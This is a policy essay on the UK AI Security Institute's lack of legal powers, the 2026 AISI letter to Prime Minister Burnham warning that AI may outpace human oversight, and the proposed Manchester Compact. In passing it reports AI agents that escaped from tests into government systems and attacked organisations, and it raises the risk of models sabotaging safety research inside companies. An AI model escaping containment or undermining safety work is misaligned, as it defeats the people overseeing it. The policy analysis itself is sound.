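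A British law might not have prevented this dispute. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, and Britain could give itself a similar power, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so threatening to keep it out would have had no effect. A company facing conflicting demands from two governments would also probably obey its own. A legal right of access would be more useful in the ordinary case, when a developer wants British customers but finds British testing inconvenient. It would also give a developer a legal obligation to cite if its own government asked it to stay away from AISI.

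### Narayan puts safety first

Narayan spoke at Imperial College London in October, the day after the access news. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to be guided by "a non-negotiable priority: the safety of the British public". In February 2025, the government had announced AISI's new name under a headline about tackling security risks "to unleash growth". An earlier ministerial statement to the UK Parliament about the institute had promised safety and a "new era of wealth and prosperity" in the same sentence. Those texts presented safety at least partly as a means to growth and prosperity, whereas Narayan treated it as an end in itself.

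He still wanted AI to help scientists discover medicines, give care workers more time and make businesses more productive, but "above all" he wanted it to leave human beings in charge. He also said that Britain was crossing into "the age of super intelligence", shortly after telling his party conference that the country had in effect banned the technology and did not need a bill to do so.

Narayan compared the present with the early industrial revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws, and pointed to the more than 100 technical specialists at AISI.

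The comparison also shows that AISI lacks legal authority. Britain had factory laws before it appointed inspectors in 1833, but in 2026 it had no AI law for AISI to enforce. AISI's staff, however expert, can inspect a developer only by invitation.

Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which left him to judge when legislation was needed. Butcher lists narrower measures from the Telegraph's preview of the speech. Ministers would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. They would also use advanced AI to defend government departments and increase the National Cyber Security Centre's help for businesses. Requiring a water company to report breaches could reveal an attack quickly, but it would place no obligation on the developer of the model that the attacker used.

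Other warnings were about the dangers of AI rather than customers' trust in it. Butcher reports that the heads of Britain's three main intelligence agencies had warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI against sensitive infrastructure. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the leading companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, and that superintelligent AI might arrive within 12 months.

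### MPs use the growth argument to ask for powers

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry the day after the speech. It first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last. In the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said the country could not let companies "unleash dangers they cannot control".

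Five weeks later, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They argue that Britain must spread AI through its economy and that "this will not happen if AI is not trusted". Using OECD estimates, they calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They write that incidents in which agents escaped from tests and got into government systems have damaged trust.

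The financial figures are the upper end of a range, and they measure what AI might be worth, not how much of that value depends on safety. British firms' use of AI had also kept rising while public doubts remained. So the economic premise is no better supported than it was when Kyle used it in Munich.

Ministers had used the growth argument to explain why voluntary testing was valuable, but the cross-party committee of MPs used it to explain why voluntary testing was not enough. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a legal right to examine models, a duty on developers to report incidents and a power to halt a release. It also wanted controls on how companies train models and use them internally, and protection for whistleblowers. People who fear a catastrophe have for years wanted most of these measures, which a retailer with an unreliable chatbot would not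 need.

### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November the directors of the AI Security Institute sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter, and he had it published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned him about the speed of AI development and the weakness of the methods for keeping it safe.

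De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their example that OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. De Zoete and Burnikell said it was highly uncertain how far this might go. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI would build more capable AI without any human involvement.

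They then told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", they said, and no reliable evidence shows that these techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they remained "highly uncertain".

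Much of this had already appeared in the institute's 2025 research agenda and trends report. The newer part of the letter was the evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, which leaves less time to find better safety methods.

The institute was also more careful than some of the coverage suggested. Reuters attributed the statement that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, but the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that those were the prime minister's own words.

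### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November, Burnham read two passages of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. He called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI" and said that humans must stay in control of the technology. He warned in a written statement that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

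Burnham also told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. The figure counts reports to the National Cyber Security Centre, so some of the increase may come from people looking harder for signs of AI. Officials suspected that AI had helped in a recent attack that forced the work and pensions department's services offline, but they were still investigating. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and said that even people in the industry were becoming worried by the pace and wanted governments to intervene.

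His main proposal was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude during Britain's G20 presidency. It would have four guardrails. The table pairs each with the most closely related gap in British policy that Byrne's committee had identified 12 days earlier.

| Burnham's guardrail | Related gap in British policy |
|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | No power to restrict or halt a model |
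| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | No mandatory incident reporting |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | No legal right of access to models |
| AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |

The last gap concerns models that anyone can download, which a developer cannot recall after discovering a danger.

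Burnham gave MPs quite a strong version of the third guardrail, suggesting that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. His office's summary leaves this idea out. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether developers would accept the four principles. Burnham answered that his proposals had come partly from talking to developers. That shows some goodwill, but developers can support a principle without agreeing to disclose confidential information.

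At home, Burnham promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had set aside £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's share could be large or very small, depending on how ministers divide the money. The cyber security bill would cover data centres and essential services, require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increase fines. It would regulate the organisations that attackers target, while Burnham only asked AI developers to be transparent and to work with AISI.

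An international agreement will be difficult. AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. But Burnham will not host the leaders' summit until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. The G20 also includes the United States, and according to Butcher, President Trump thinks American developers should largely police themselves. That may be why Burnham used Trump's word "guardrails" and told MPs he had borrowed it.

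### Is the institute still enough?

AISI had more influence in late November than at any time since the Bletchley summit. Yet the argument in its letter suggests that its usual work, testing models shortly before release, covers less and less of the danger. If a company uses a new model to build the next one, the model could do harm or sabotage safety research months before its release. AISI has studied how to control AI systems inside companies, but it has no right to see how any company uses them.

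Another problem, Byrne's committee points out, is that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Suppose AISI thought a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer thought its safeguards were adequate. AISI could argue its case to the developer and to ministers, but neither AISI nor ministers have a specific power to stop the release.

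In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it should rely less on privileged access. Other public bodies and American non-profits now compete to provide an alternative to that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to support the assurance industry and to work on ways to verify claims about AI systems, identify agents and trace what they do. They argue that Britain could be an honest broker on these questions because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

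This research would be valuable for the Manchester Compact, since governments will hesitate to accept limits on AI if they cannot check whether others are keeping to them. AISI could also usefully do this research whenever Washington withheld a model. But no one could use the resulting methods to check a developer's claims unless the developer allowed it.

The campaign group ControlAI proposes the more direct step of turning AISI into an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards on the most advanced models. AISI would then no longer depend on the goodwill of companies within reach of British law. But developers now show the institute weaknesses in unreleased products partly because it cannot punish them. Engineers might be much less open with a body that could fine their employer, and some of AISI's researchers might not want to become inspectors.

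Byrne's committee suggests a division of labour that would avoid some of this. Ministers accountable to Parliament would decide which risks are acceptable, and scientists would advise them. AISI could then remain mainly a research body, while a minister or a separate regulator could demand a model or stop its release. Developers would still know that bad test results could have consequences, so they would probably become somewhat more guarded. That seems a reasonable trade-off for being able to act on the results.

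### Did the growth message preserve the warning or delay the law?

Defenders of the growth message can point to the people who wrote the letter. When Burnham needed advice, he could turn to an institute that had tested leading models for three years, which no government could have assembled in a month. For much of that time, the ministers in charge of the institute cared mainly about growth. AISI's supporters gave them a reason to keep funding research on loss of control by telling them that security made adoption possible. The institute also stayed independent enough to give the prime minister bad news that he could publish, at a time when officials in Washington had told its American counterpart to pause public reports.

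There is little direct evidence, however, that the institute needed saving. No minister is known to have proposed closing it or ending its work on loss of control. Burnham credited the institute to Rishi Sunak, who founded it in 2023, when the main argument for it was the danger from AI. At most, the growth message helped sustain the institute from early 2025 to the summer of 2026.

Events explain the timing of the change much better. AISI's experts had already warned about loss of control in December 2025, and ministers responded with a press release about growth and public services. Ministers changed their tone only after agents had attacked real organisations, intelligence chiefs had raised the alarm and company insiders had begun to resign. A government without an AI institute would probably have had to say something about those events too.

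AISI's survival seems to have affected the content of Burnham's warning more than its date. The attack on the work and pensions department gave him a reason to talk about cyber defence, the subject of most of his firm commitments, but not about AI that improves itself. For that part of the warning he relied on the institute's letter and his conversations with AI companies, and he would have been easier to dismiss if he had had only the companies' word for it.

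The delay in legislating is the most serious charge against the growth message. Labour promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but 28 months later the institute still depended on developers inviting it to test their models. The growth message gave ministers an easy answer whenever someone asked about legal powers, as Clark's reply in July 2025 shows, though they reportedly also wanted to please the Trump administration. A minister who had been warning of a national catastrophe would have found it harder to change the subject to adoption.

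How much those months mattered depends on what the law would have contained. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules on the most capable models until August 2026, so a British bill introduced in 2025 might have had little effect by the time the agents began to misbehave. Even so, it could have given ministers mandatory incident reports and a right to examine models on sale in Britain, though it would not have forced the White House to share Mythos 5.1. Ministers would also not have had to start drafting a law in the middle of a crisis.
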